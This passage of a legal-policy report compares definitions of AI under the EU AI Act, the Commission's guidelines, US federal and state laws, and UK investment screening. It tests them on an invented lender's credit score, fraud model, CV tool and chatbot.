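| Can influence its surroundings | Yes, a loan officer relies on it |

Most elements of the Act's definition of an AI system exclude very little. As Villalobos-Quesada notes in *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, tax calculators and rule-based spell checkers also run on machines, have objectives and produce outputs that can influence something. Even the autonomy requirement is easy to meet, because the Commission considers it enough that a person enters the data and the system then generates the output on its own.

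That leaves inference, which has two meanings in recital 12. One is getting an output from an input, which any calculator does. The other is the ability to derive a model from data, and the Commission explains that the phrase in Article 3(1) refers to this stage, when developers build the system. Staff at the invented lender wrote the eligibility rule themselves rather than deriving it from data, so the rule is not AI. The weights in the credit score were derived from several thousand past loans, so on a plain reading the score is AI.

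The Commission counts some systems with hand-written rules as AI, such as early expert systems for medical diagnosis. The law-firm blog Data Protection Report sees this as a contradiction in recital 12 that the guidelines made worse. The best explanation for the different treatment is probably that an expert system chains many rules together and reaches conclusions nobody wrote down, while the lender's rule only checks an applicant's age and income.

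### Two readings of paragraph 42

The Commission published the guidelines in February 2025 and kept the most disputed sentences when it formally adopted them in July. Paragraphs 32 to 34 describe supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples paired with the correct answer and applies what it learned to new cases. They cover systems such as a spam filter trained on emails that people have labelled and fraud detection trained on labelled transactions. Fitting a logistic regression to past loans, each labelled as repaid or defaulted, matches this description exactly.

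Paragraph 42 then appears to remove logistic regression from the definition. It excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, and those that speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". The European Commission reasons that these models can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing". It adds that many years of established use could be a sign that a system does not go beyond such processing.

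The paragraph can be read broadly, as excluding every system based on linear or logistic regression, or narrowly, as excluding only systems that help with optimisation (searching for the values that make some quantity as large or small as possible). On the narrow reading, software that finds a regression's weights faster would be outside the Act, but a credit-scoring system that uses those weights would not.

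The grammar favours the narrow reading, because the sentence excludes systems that accelerate or approximate regression, not regression itself. The examples in the next two paragraphs, a machine-learning shortcut for weather simulations and a program that allocates satellite bandwidth, also support this reading. Villalobos-Quesada also thinks the Commission was probably not trying to exclude regression directly. But the sentence is confused on either reading, because logistic regression is a model that people fit by optimisation, not an optimisation method. Poretschkin and Naeven point out that speeding up or approximating optimisation generally has nothing to do with how regression models work.

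The history supports the broad reading. In late 2024, the Commission consulted companies and other interested groups on the definition. It noted in its questionnaire that statistical methods such as logistic regression had raised questions about scope. AFME, an association of banks and other financial firms, reproduced the questionnaire in its response. The guidelines mention regression only in paragraph 42, so if that paragraph concerns only optimisation software, the Commission never answered the question it had raised. The comment about many years of use also fits credit scoring better than a new shortcut for weather models.

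Others quickly adopted the broad reading. On the day the guidelines came out, Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* (2025) that the Commission had excluded logistic regression. The European Parliament's resolution *Impact of artificial intelligence on the financial sector* (2025) presents the exclusion as settled, but it repeats the Commission's sentence almost word for word, so it is just as ambiguous.

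### The civil-liberties objection

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a rights group, argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that logistic regression falls under the Act when it is used in decisions about people. ICCL reads paragraph 42 of the Commission's guidelines together with paragraph 45, which distinguishes adjustments that improve a system's computing performance from adjustments to its decision-making model. Using logistic regression to decide who gets a public benefit would involve adjusting the decision-making model, so ICCL concludes that the exclusion does not apply.

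ICCL's argument only partly works. Paragraph 45 is about systems that adjust themselves automatically, and a finished credit score does not adjust itself. ICCL has to treat the original fitting of the weights as the adjustment, which is a possible reading but not an obvious one.

ICCL's other argument is stronger. Under recital 12, the capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing because it enables "learning, reasoning or modelling". In paragraph 42 of its guidelines, the Commission accepts that the excluded models can infer but denies that they go beyond basic data processing. This contradicts the recital, and the Act takes precedence over the guidelines. The Commission also contradicts itself. In paragraph 46, it describes basic data processing as involving no learning at any stage, but a logistic regression learns its weights from data.

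ICCL also calls it bizarre to consider how long people have used a method. This criterion would be hard to apply consistently. Gradient boosting is about 25 years old and was the most common type of model in British finance in 2024, so a bank could argue that gradient boosting is well established too.

Paragraph 49 contains another exclusion that could affect statistical models. It covers systems whose performance "a basic statistical learning rule" could achieve, even if they technically use machine learning. The Commission's examples are very simple, such as always predicting the historical average price of a share. A credit score does much more, since predicting the average default rate for everyone could not distinguish good borrowers from bad ones.

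The Commission does not define "basic". If the word covered logistic regression, a gradient-boosted model that predicted no better than a logistic regression would also be outside the Act. A lender could then escape the law by building a worse model. The Commission seems unlikely to have intended this, so the paragraph probably covers little beyond averages and similarly simple forecasts.

### Who asked for the exclusion

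Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had acted at the request of the financial sector, especially banks. Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies and was one of the seven associations behind the 2024 statement, says it and other finance groups helped move the Commission towards a narrower definition. It also concedes that the status of long-established statistical models is still open to interpretation.

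The consultation may have helped them. *Relazione feedback consultazione Commissione UE su pratiche vietate* (2025), a report on the responses, found widespread concern that the definition would include traditional software. It also warned that the respondents were a skewed group and might not fully represent the people most affected by AI.

In their 2024 statement, the associations gave three main reasons for excluding traditional credit scoring: it follows predetermined rules, does not change itself and is transparent. The first is only half true, because people choose the formula but the weights come from past loans. The second is true of most logistic regressions but has little legal force, since adaptation is optional under Article 3(1). Transparency is a better reason for treating logistic regression leniently, but the definition doesn't mention it. The associations also described decision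 trees as a traditional technique, although paragraph 42 names only regression.

The European Central Bank (2026), which supervises the euro area's large banks, made a more careful version of the transparency argument in an opinion in March 2026. It asked lawmakers to exclude generalised linear models (GLMs) used for credit scoring from the high-risk category, because how they work can be fully explained with a small and stable set of numbers. The exclusion would not cover GLMs that form part of a more complex AI system. The request also suggests that the guidelines had not settled whether GLMs count as AI, since a bank whose model was clearly not AI would not need an exemption from the rules for high-risk AI.

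The guidelines are not binding, so they could not have settled the question. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Court has ruled on credit scores, but under data-protection law, which applies whether or not AI produces the score. Until it rules on the Act's definition of AI, a national authority could follow the broad reading, the narrow one or neither.

### Two scorecards that almost agree

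Poretschkin and Naeven, who work at a German research institute, suggest asking how far data shaped the model. They distinguish five levels:

| Level | What the data determine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A rule written by staff |
| 1 | The numbers in a fixed formula | Logistic regression with inputs chosen by people |
| 2 | Which of several listed options to use | Logistic regression with inputs chosen automatically |
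| 3 | The structure of the model | A decision tree |
| 4 | Also how the model represents its inputs | A neural network |

They conclude that levels 3 and 4 are AI under the Act and that level 0 is not. Levels 1 and 2 are unclear, though level 1 would probably not count as AI on the broad reading of paragraph 42. They don't mention gradient boosting, but it belongs on level 3 because it builds its trees from the data.

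To test the scheme, the researchers built two credit scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. A scorecard divides each input into ranges, such as income bands, and awards points for each range. For the semi-automated scorecard, a decision-tree program chose the ranges and another program chose the inputs. For the manual one, the researchers made both choices themselves, with the help of statistics. For both, they then fitted a logistic regression and converted its weights to points.

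The two scorecards gave nearly identical results. The semi-automated scorecard had an 85.2% chance of ranking a random borrower who repaid above a random one who defaulted, compared with 85.0% for the manual scorecard. One recent late payment and a monthly income of 6,000 would together give a borrower −13 points on the semi-automated scorecard and −14 on the manual one. Since 20 points double the odds of repayment, one point changes them by about 3.5%.

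Yet the semi-automated scorecard is on level 3 and the manual one on level 1, because the researchers give a whole system the level of its highest component. The Act might therefore apply to one and not the other. The Act contains no such rule, but looking only at the final step would miss much of what was determined from the data. The ECB's exception for GLMs inside more complex systems raises the same problem, because it is unclear whether automatic income bands make a scorecard complex.

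Manual changes made after the automatic step can also change a system's level. Poretschkin and Naeven argue that merging two similar income bands leaves the scorecard on level 3, while replacing all the automatic ranges with hand-picked ones removes its ability to infer. A regulator could not always tell from the finished table of points which kind of change had been made, and would need records of how the bank developed it.

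### A symptom checker without a clear answer

Villalobos-Quesada applied the seven elements to SPIDeRR, a system that uses an online questionnaire to estimate a person's probability of having certain rheumatic diseases. Researchers chose the model's questions, and a logistic regression then found the weights, which will stay fixed once the system is in use. SPIDeRR is therefore on level 1 of the scale above.

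The system clearly runs on a machine, has an objective, and produces an output that can influence patients and doctors. It does not adapt, but the definition does not require it to. Villalobos-Quesada found autonomy and inference during development, when the computer worked out the weights, but little or none in use, when the system only applies a formula that someone could calculate by hand. Because the Act and the guidelines contain no explanation of how to weigh these two stages, the analysis reaches no firm answer.

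The guidelines are more helpful than this suggests. In paragraph 10, the Commission explains that an element of the definition may be present during development and absent during use. Inference during development should therefore satisfy the inference requirement. SPIDeRR should also meet the autonomy requirement, because in use it generates its own output from the answers a patient enters. The main remaining reason to exclude it from the definition is paragraph 42, which Villalobos-Quesada reads narrowly.

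Villalobos-Quesada has already seen researchers respond to the uncertainty by treating simple statistical tools as AI to be safe, and cites a Dutch organisation that recommends erring on the side of caution. Companies that want to avoid the Act's duties have an incentive to argue that such tools are not AI.

### Is it AI, and is it high-risk?

Qualifying as AI does not by itself bring many duties. The European Commission expects that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act. The heavier duties apply only to high-risk systems, which are in a listed sensitive use or are part of certain regulated products. At the invented lender, the two tests give different results for different systems:

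| System | Is it AI? | Is it high-risk if it is AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility rule written by staff | No | – |
| Logistic regression credit score | Disputed | Yes, for essential loans |
| Gradient-boosted fraud model | Yes | No, the list exempts fraud detection |
| Language model that ranks CVs | Yes | Yes |
| Customer chatbot | Yes | No, but customers must know it is AI |

The word "essential" comes from the Act's list of high-risk uses. The European Commission interprets it in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026). Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains that, under this interpretation, a credit check is high-risk when it controls access to an essential service such as a mortgage or a bank account. Premium credit cards do not count as essential, so the same model could be high-risk when a bank uses it for mortgages but not when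 it uses it for premium cards.

Insurance shows why the definition of AI and the high-risk list should be treated as separate tests. The Act's high-risk list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not for car or home insurance. A car insurer would therefore have no high-risk duties for its GLM even if the model counted as AI. For a life insurer that uses a GLM to set prices, whether those duties apply depends on whether the model meets the definition.

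Excluding logistic regression from the definition of AI would also have wider effects than excluding it from the high-risk category. The Act bans some uses of AI, including certain kinds of social scoring, and those bans would not apply to logistic regression if it were not AI. Under the ECB's proposal they would still apply, because it changes only which systems are high-risk. AFME nevertheless cites the ECB in its response to the 2026 draft guidelines, where it argues that static logistic regression should not count as AI at all.

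### Replacing the credit score

Suppose the lender replaces its logistic regression with gradient boosting. For the applicant from the earlier example, who spends 40% of income on debt and has missed one payment, the predicted probability of default rises from 27% to 33%. If the loan officer normally approves anyone below 35%, the applicant gets the loan either way.

| | Logistic regression | Gradient boosting |
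|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of default | 27% | 33% |
| Usual decision | Approve | Approve |
| Duties if paragraph 42 excludes all regression | None under the Act | High-risk duties |
| Duties if it excludes only optimisation software | High-risk duties | High-risk duties |

Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) lists the main duties for high-risk systems as risk management, data governance, transparency, human oversight and registration in an EU database. Breaching them can lead to a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Data Protection Report. A 2021 study for the Commission estimated that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to make one product compliant. Banks may have less to do, since complying with existing financial rules satisfies some of the duties.

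A rejected applicant loses the same loan whether the lender used a regression or a set of decision trees, although the two models would reject some different people. Biased records of past loans could also distort the weights of a regression as easily as the branches of a tree. A regression is much easier to read than hundreds of trees, which is a good reason to lighten the duties on explaining the model but a much weaker reason to drop the duties on data quality.

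Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI systems?*, warn that companies could exploit the difference. They are especially concerned about rule-based systems that contain results from statistics or machine learning. A lender could, for example, fit a logistic regression, copy the resulting points into a spreadsheet and describe the spreadsheet as a set of fixed rules. They also discuss COMPAS, an American tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, as an example of fairly simple software with serious consequences. They propose looking at whether people have limited control over a system instead of how technically complex it is.

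The proposal would shift attention from the method to the risk, but it might not settle the lender's case. Staff can easily inspect and change the weights of a logistic regression, which suggests a high degree of control, but they have much less control in practice if they routinely follow the score without questioning it.

### How many systems the Act reaches

Before the Act existed, the Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. Two German studies have since produced higher figures, but they counted different things.

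In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023) worked with experts in law and computer science to classify AI products and projects listed on Lernende Systeme, a German online platform. Using the Act's first draft of April 2021, they found that it would regulate about 30% of these systems and that the rest would be low-risk. They describe this as a first assessment because the platform's list is not representative.

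The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* covers 628 German AI start-ups with 2,451 use cases. Its researchers took descriptions from the companies' websites, classified them with the help of a language model and had legal experts review the results. They then gave each start-up the highest risk level of any of its use cases. They could not classify 69 start-ups. Of the other 559:

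| Highest risk level | Start-ups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 25.4% |
| Transparency duties only | 147 | 26.3% |
| Low-risk | 270 | 48.3% |

The 30% in the earlier study should be compared with 51.7%, the share with either kind of duty, rather than with 25.4%. Part of the difference may come from the spread of generative AI, which often brings transparency duties. Among the 111 start-ups that offered generative AI, 59% had transparency duties without being high-risk.

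The institute concludes that the high-risk share is well above the Commission's estimate. But the Commission estimated a share of applications, while the institute reports a share of start-ups, which had an average of 3.9 use cases each. If 7.2% of use cases were high-risk and they were spread at random, the share of start-ups with at least one would be:

1 − (1 − 0.072)^3.9 = 25%

So the institute's result could be consistent with the Commission's estimate. Because use cases within a start-up tend to resemble each other, the true share of use cases is probably higher than 7.2%, but the published start-up figures don't show how much higher.

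The high-risk share would rise to 34% if all 69 unclassified start-ups were high-risk and fall to 23% if none were. The researchers also ignored the exemptions in Article 6(3), under which some systems in sensitive areas avoid high-risk status. Applying them could only lower the share.

Both studies measure how many AI systems are high-risk or otherwise subject to duties, not how many systems count as AI. Their samples consist of products that their makers already called AI, so nearly all would meet the definition. A bank's logistic regression scorecard would probably not appear on a platform for AI projects or in a list of AI start-ups. Measuring how much the definition matters would require classifying a sample of ordinary business software, including such scorecards, under both readings of paragraph 42.

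### More time, but the same definition

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. In June 2026, the European Parliament and the member states' governments postponed them by adopting a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), the duties now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems, including credit scores, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

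The Commission's proposal for the package left the definition of AI unchanged. The Luxembourg bankers' association ABBL called this a major source of uncertainty and asked for an explicit exclusion of linear and logistic regression. The Commission has not resolved the dispute in its guidelines either. The draft it published in May 2026 deals with the high-risk category, and in September Villalobos-Quesada still used the July 2025 text on the definition.

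The definition and the bans have applied since February 2025. Data Protection Report advises companies not to rely on the definition to avoid the bans, because a banned practice would probably break other laws even if the software were not AI. It also notes that the fines for banned practices are higher, at up to 7% of worldwide turnover.

Many existing credit scores may escape the high-risk duties whichever reading is adopted. In a footnote to paragraph 42, the Commission points out that the Act protects systems already in use before the duties begin. It gives the start date as August 2, 2026, which presumably moves with the postponement. The high-risk rules apply to these systems only if their owners change them substantially after that date or a public authority uses them. A lender could therefore keep an old logistic regression without taking on the new duties, but would lose that protection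 if it replaced the model with gradient boosting after the deadline.

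## Definitions of AI in American and British law

Neither the United States nor Britain has a general AI law like the EU's, so neither has a single definition that sets the reach of its AI rules. Congress has written two main definitions, and the most detailed British one is in a rule about buying companies. All three are easier to apply to a logistic regression credit score than the definition in the EU's AI Act. They are harder to apply to the lender's hand-written eligibility rule.

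### Two federal definitions

The older American definition is section 238(g) of the defence authorisation act for the 2019 fiscal year, one of the yearly laws that set policy for the US military. Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* and a commentary from Stanford Law School reproduce its five alternatives. A system counts as AI if it meets any one of them:

1. It works in varying and unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or it can learn from experience and improve when given data.
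2. It solves tasks that need human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action.
3. It is meant to think or act like a human, as with neural networks.
4. It is a set of techniques, including machine learning, meant to approximate a cognitive task.
5. It is meant to act rationally, like a software agent or robot that perceives, plans and acts to achieve goals.

The list in section 238(g) mixes two ways of defining AI. Sun and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Krafft and others, which found that AI researchers tend to define AI by its technical function, while policymakers compare it to human thought and behaviour. A system needs to meet only one of the alternatives in the list, so the widest ones determine how much the definition covers. A logistic regression, for example, is a form of machine learning, so it probably qualifies under the first and fourth alternatives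 even though it does not think like a human.

The comparison with humans is also hard to apply to simple software. For example, it is unclear whether deciding if an applicant meets a lender's conditions requires human-like cognition. The task used to take a clerk's judgement, but if a two-line program can do it, perhaps it never required such cognition.

Congress meant this list to be temporary, and the same section told the Secretary of Defense to produce a definition by August 13, 2019. In November 2019, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* noted that the US government still had no official definition, only the one Congress had written for use in that section. Other laws then used the same text.

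The second definition, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), comes from a law that Congress passed at the start of 2021 to coordinate federal AI research. Its first sentence, in the U.S. Code's *§ 9401. Definitions* (2022), follows the OECD's 2019 wording almost exactly. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives people have set. The second sentence, which a Saint Louis University library guide quotes in full, describes how these systems use inputs to perceive an environment, turn those perceptions into models "through analysis in an automated manner", and use the models to work out options.

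Those three steps also come from the OECD, whose 2019 background work allowed for models built by hand. Congress included only models built by automated analysis. Fitting a logistic regression to past loans is automated analysis, so the credit score qualifies. The eligibility rule makes decisions, as the definition's first sentence requires, but no analysis produced its age and income limits. It therefore falls outside the definition, unless a court read the second sentence as describing typical AI systems rather than setting a requirement.

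Congress has not followed the OECD's 2023 revision. The U.S. Code (2024) still refers to human-defined objectives, and its list of outputs does not include content. The definition probably still covers chatbots, since an answer to a customer's question easily counts as an option "for information or action".

### Which rules use which definition

Laws about the government's own use of AI, including the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, mostly rely on the definition in section 238(g). Presidents have preferred the one in 9401(3) for broader policy. Joe Biden used it in his 2023 executive order on AI, and Donald Trump used it in a January 2025 order that reversed much of Biden's approach.

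The White House budget office also uses the section 238(g) definition in its April 2025 memorandum to federal agencies, but adds notes on interpreting it. One excludes systems that only follow rules defined by people. Another bars agencies from excluding a system as too simple because of its type of model or small number of parameters. Agencies must therefore count logistic regression as AI, but not a hand-written rule. This is almost the reverse of the European Commission's reasoning in paragraph 42 of its guidelines, where a model's simplicity and long use count in favour of excluding it.

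The notes bind agencies, which must also publish lists of their AI systems, but they do not bind banks or courts. Neither federal definition by itself creates duties for a private lender. Trump's "Super Intelligence" order may produce a third definition, but an executive order cannot amend a statute, so the existing two will stay in force until Congress changes them.

### How closely the states follow the OECD

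State legislatures, which started later, have mostly used the OECD's newer wording. Four laws from 2024 and 2025 show how close they are:

| State law | What it takes from the OECD's 2023 wording | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024, on high-risk AI, as first passed | "Infers", explicit or implicit objectives, content | Leaves out autonomy and adaptiveness |
| Illinois, 2024, on AI in employment | The same | Leaves out both, and names generative AI |
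| California, 2024, a common definition for several state codes | "Infer", explicit or implicit objectives, autonomy | Leaves out adaptiveness and the list of outputs |
| Texas, 2025, on responsible AI | The same as Colorado | The same as Colorado |

The omissions make little difference, because the OECD sets no minimum for autonomy or adaptiveness. In all four laws, as in the EU, borderline cases depend on the word "infer". But none of these states has an equivalent of paragraph 42, so a logistic regression that calculates a probability of default falls within the definition on a plain reading. The lender's duties, if any, depend on the rest of each law, such as its rules on hiring.

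Some state legislation still uses the OECD's older wording. Utah's 2024 law on AI policy refers to predictions, recommendations and decisions, without mentioning inference or content. The frontier-model bill that the New York legislature passed in June 2025 uses the 2019 wording, including the three steps in the federal statute. A company that operates nationally therefore encounters both the older and newer versions of the OECD's text.

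### Britain's two characteristics

Britain has no general AI statute that defines the term. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025) found no legislation specific to the development or use of AI, and the government proposed none when it answered a parliamentary committee in January 2025, according to DAC Beachcroft, a law firm. Ministers have since become more open to legislating. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), told another committee's chair in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October the government tabled an amendment to a cyber security bill that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026).

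The British government's main policy document on AI is still its March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which describes two characteristics of AI instead of defining it. According to the UK chapter of the Legal 500, a guide to law firms, "adaptivity" means a system can infer patterns in data that people cannot easily see, and "autonomy" means it can make decisions without human input.

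The white paper defines AI by these characteristics because they cause problems for regulators. People may struggle to explain the results of a system that has found its own patterns, or to establish who is responsible when a system acts on its own. Existing regulators, such as those for finance or medicines, can use the characteristics to work out what AI means in their own fields.

This approach separates two of the lender's systems that most legal definitions treat alike. The gradient-boosted fraud model is both adaptive and autonomous, because it finds combinations of inputs that nobody suggested and blocks applications by itself. The logistic regression has little of either characteristic, because anyone can read its handful of weights and a loan officer makes the decision. The word "adaptivity" can mislead, because in the white paper it can describe a system that was trained once and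 never changes, while the OECD uses a similar term for systems that keep changing after deployment.

Two characteristics are enough for guidance, but a company that has to decide whether it is breaking the law needs a firmer test.

### The law on buying AI companies

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets the British government block or set conditions on deals that threaten national security. Buyers must notify the government before they take control of a company with certain activities in any of 17 sensitive areas, one of which is AI. The usual trigger is a stake of more than 25%. A deal completed without approval is legally void, so the definition of AI can determine whether a buyer owns the company.

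The UK Government's *Schedule 3 Artificial intelligence* defines AI as technology for programming or training a device or software to do three things:

- perceive environments through data
- interpret data with automated processing "designed to approximate cognitive abilities"
- make recommendations, predictions or decisions

All three must serve a specific objective. The schedule lists nine cognitive abilities, which include reasoning, learning, problem solving and decision-making.

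This definition is very wide. It includes "programming" as well as "training", so it could cover rules written by hand, and a program that approves or rejects people arguably approximates decision-making. It also does not specify a technique, so it gives no basis for distinguishing logistic regression from gradient boosting. A private member's bill on AI regulation (one that the government did not introduce) starts its definition with the same phrase about programming or training.

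The schedule then covers a company only if it researches AI, or develops or produces something that uses AI, for one of three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; or cyber security. The lender's credit score and chatbot serve none of these. Its fraud model might, since a fraudulent application is an event and the model identifies it. On that reading, a buyer of the whole lender would have to notify the government because of one piece of software. On a much looser reading, the CV tool might also count, because it identifies people worth interviewing.

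Businesses have complained about this breadth. In the UK Government's *Report on the National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2024), some suggested removing AI for farming and medical diagnosis, although others thought generative AI needed to be added. The report also contains the most useful official figures on the AI category, which cover January 2022 to March 2024:

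| Compulsory and retrospective filings | Reviewed | Called in for detailed review | Call-in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked to AI | 214 | 11 | 5.1% |
| Not linked to AI | 1,257 | 61 | 4.9% |
| All | 1,471 | 72 | 4.9% |

The middle row is the last row minus the first. Deals linked to AI were no more likely to be called in than other deals on the list, and about 95% of them went through without further action. By comparison, the call-in rate was 15.2% for advanced robotics and 14.1% for military and dual-use goods. A low rate doesn't prove that the AI definition is too wide, because the government may want to see many harmless deals to find a few dangerous ones. The figures also don't show how many deals were called in because of AI, since one deal can fall into several categories.

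The more recent figures vary widely from year to year. AI was linked to 15% of all call-ins in 2023/24, 21% in 2024/25 and 7% in 2025/26 (about four of the 60 call-ins that year), according to Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom government publishes the fifth annual report* (2026). The law firm A&O Shearman reports in *Business as usual* that AI fell from fourth to sixth place among the areas with the most notifications, despite rapid dealmaking in the industry. The schedule's wording did not change in these years, so the variation must come from the deals or from how companies and officials applied the wording.

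### A narrower schedule

In July 2025 the government proposed to exclude companies that only use off-the-shelf AI in their internal work. Of the 41 responses to its consultation, 25 dealt with AI, and some argued that the new draft would still cover routine business. In March 2026 ministers agreed to go further in the UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026). The revised schedule will focus on companies that create or modify AI systems, and will exclude the use of licensed third-party AI and certain changes and tests that are part of routine deployment.

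This changes who has to notify, but not necessarily the definition of AI. If the lender licenses its chatbot and CV tool, both clearly fall outside the notification requirement. It is less clear whether the fraud model does, because the lender's own analysts built it and so created an AI system. A rival that bought the same kind of model from a supplier would not have to notify on that basis.

The effect on the number of notifications may be small. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) cites the government's estimate that its proposals for all the sensitive areas together would lead to between 10 fewer and 35 more notifications a year. That is a change of between −0.8% and +2.6% from the 1,324 notifications in 2025/26. The estimate came before the March changes, which should reduce the number somewhat.

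Ministers planned to put the new rules to Parliament in 2026, but in July Kirkland & Ellis' *UK National Security and Investment Act, Update 2026* (2026) called the timing uncertain. The old schedule was still in force in August.

### Counting computation instead

Some respondents to the British consultation wanted the schedule to use a threshold for computing power. The government did not include one in its list of planned revisions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on such a threshold. It requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety information and report serious incidents.

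SB 53 defines an AI model in terms close to the OECD's, but its reach depends mostly on how much computing was used to train the model. The law applies to "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as one addition or multiplication. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer, but not the computing used to answer users. The heaviest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

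Engineers often estimate the training total for a language model with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 40 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just below the threshold.

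The lender's own models are nowhere near it. Its logistic regression has four numbers to adjust. If the computer goes through 5,000 past loans 100 times, the same formula gives:

6 × 4 × 5,000 × 100 = 12 million operations

California's threshold is about eight billion billion times higher. Training the gradient-boosted fraud model might take billions of operations, which is still far below the threshold, and the eligibility rule involves no training.

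The chatbot and the CV tool fall outside SB 53 for a different reason. Both may run on a language model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the law places its duties on the company that trained the model, not on that company's customers. Fine-tuning the model on its own documents would not make the lender a frontier developer unless the lender itself used, or intended to use, that much computing power.

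A computing-power threshold lets a company estimate before training begins whether the law will cover its model, without debating whether a program infers anything. It also exempts small developers, who could never afford that much computing power. But computing power only roughly indicates what a model can do. As training methods improve, a model below the threshold can match an older one above it. SB 53 therefore requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027.

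The choice of threshold also determines which models a law covers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. The US Treasury uses the same figure in its rule on investment in Chinese AI, but a lower one, 10²⁴, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The example model with 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore exceed both 10²⁵ thresholds but not California's.

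This kind of threshold suits laws about dangers that grow with a model's general abilities. It would be useless for regulating credit decisions, because a model that wrongly denies people loans may need only 12 million operations.

### Five systems under five definitions

The table applies the definitions to the lender's systems and gives the words that decide each case. It shows only whether a system is AI and leaves out further conditions, such as the three British purposes.

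| | OECD (2023 wording) | EU AI Act | US section 238(g) | US 9401(3) | UK investment screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility rule | Disputed: "infers" | Out: rules "defined solely by natural persons" | Disputed: "approximate a cognitive task" | Out: no "analysis in an automated manner" | Disputed: "programming", "decision-making" |
| Logistic regression credit score | In: "infers", "predictions" | Disputed: "infers", as read in paragraph 42 | In: "machine learning" | In: "models", "predictions" | In: "predictions" |
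| Gradient-boosted fraud model | In: "infers", "decisions" | In: "infers", "decisions" | In: "machine learning" | In: "models", "decisions" | In: "decisions" |
| CV-ranking tool | In: "recommendations" | In: "recommendations" | In: "neural networks" | In: "recommendations" | In: "recommendations" |
| Chatbot | In: "content" | In: "content" | In: "neural networks" | In: "options for information" | In: "communication" |

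The definitions agree on the last three systems, despite their very different wording, and disagree only about the two simplest.

Whether the eligibility rule counts as AI depends on whether the definition refers to how the software was made. The EU's recital and 9401(3) both do, and both exclude the rule. Section 238(g) and the British schedule refer mainly to what software does, so they could cover a rule that approves or rejects people, which a clerk used to do. The first alternative in section 238(g) doesn't cover it, because a fixed rule neither learns nor copes with unpredictable circumstances. The fourth might, although the budget office's notes exclude such a rule for federal agencies. The OECD has left open whether such a rule counts as AI.

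Whether the credit score counts as AI is in doubt only in the EU, and only because of the Commission's guidelines. Article 3(1) uses the same verb, "infers", as the OECD, Texas and Illinois definitions, so if paragraph 42 of the guidelines is read narrowly, the credit score would be marked "in" across the whole row.

The British government would probably reject a lender's argument that a weighted sum falls outside the schedule because it estimates a probability and was never designed to approximate a cognitive ability. That argument would also exclude the boosted trees and leave the schedule covering very little ordinary machine learning.

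Meeting the definition of AI matters most in the EU, where it could subject the credit score to the duties for high-risk systems. The US federal definitions impose no duties on the lender, and the British definition matters only if somebody buys the company.

### One definition or several

The OECD and the drafters of the Council of Europe's treaty favour a common definition, mainly so that rules work across borders. Sun and colleagues support consistent terms because shared wording helps regulators enforce a law more evenly and helps developers see their responsibilities more clearly. A court could also learn from how foreign courts had interpreted a shared phrase.

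But Sun and colleagues also found that countries which copied the OECD's text copied its ambiguities. The definitions that apply in Texas and Germany use the same verb, but a bank that uses the same credit-scoring model in both places has to deal with the Commission's guidance about regression only in Germany. Countries would need common guidance or common test cases, as well as shared wording, to reach the same results.

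Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026), a handbook for people who write and interpret laws, instead holds that no single definition of AI is correct. It treats each definition as a choice that depends on context and can greatly affect a law's scope and enforcement. The British white paper similarly leaves the details to individual regulators. Matthijs Maas's 2023 survey of AI terms, as described by Sun and colleagues, separates technological, sociotechnical and regulatory purposes for defining AI, which may require different definitions.

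There is a good argument for defining AI differently in different laws. An official checking company sales for security risks can use a wide definition, because most deals will pass within 30 working days. A legislator who attaches heavy fines to every system the definition covers needs a narrower one. However, a firm may then have to classify the same software again for each rule, and a figure collected under one definition is a poor guide to the reach of a law that uses another.

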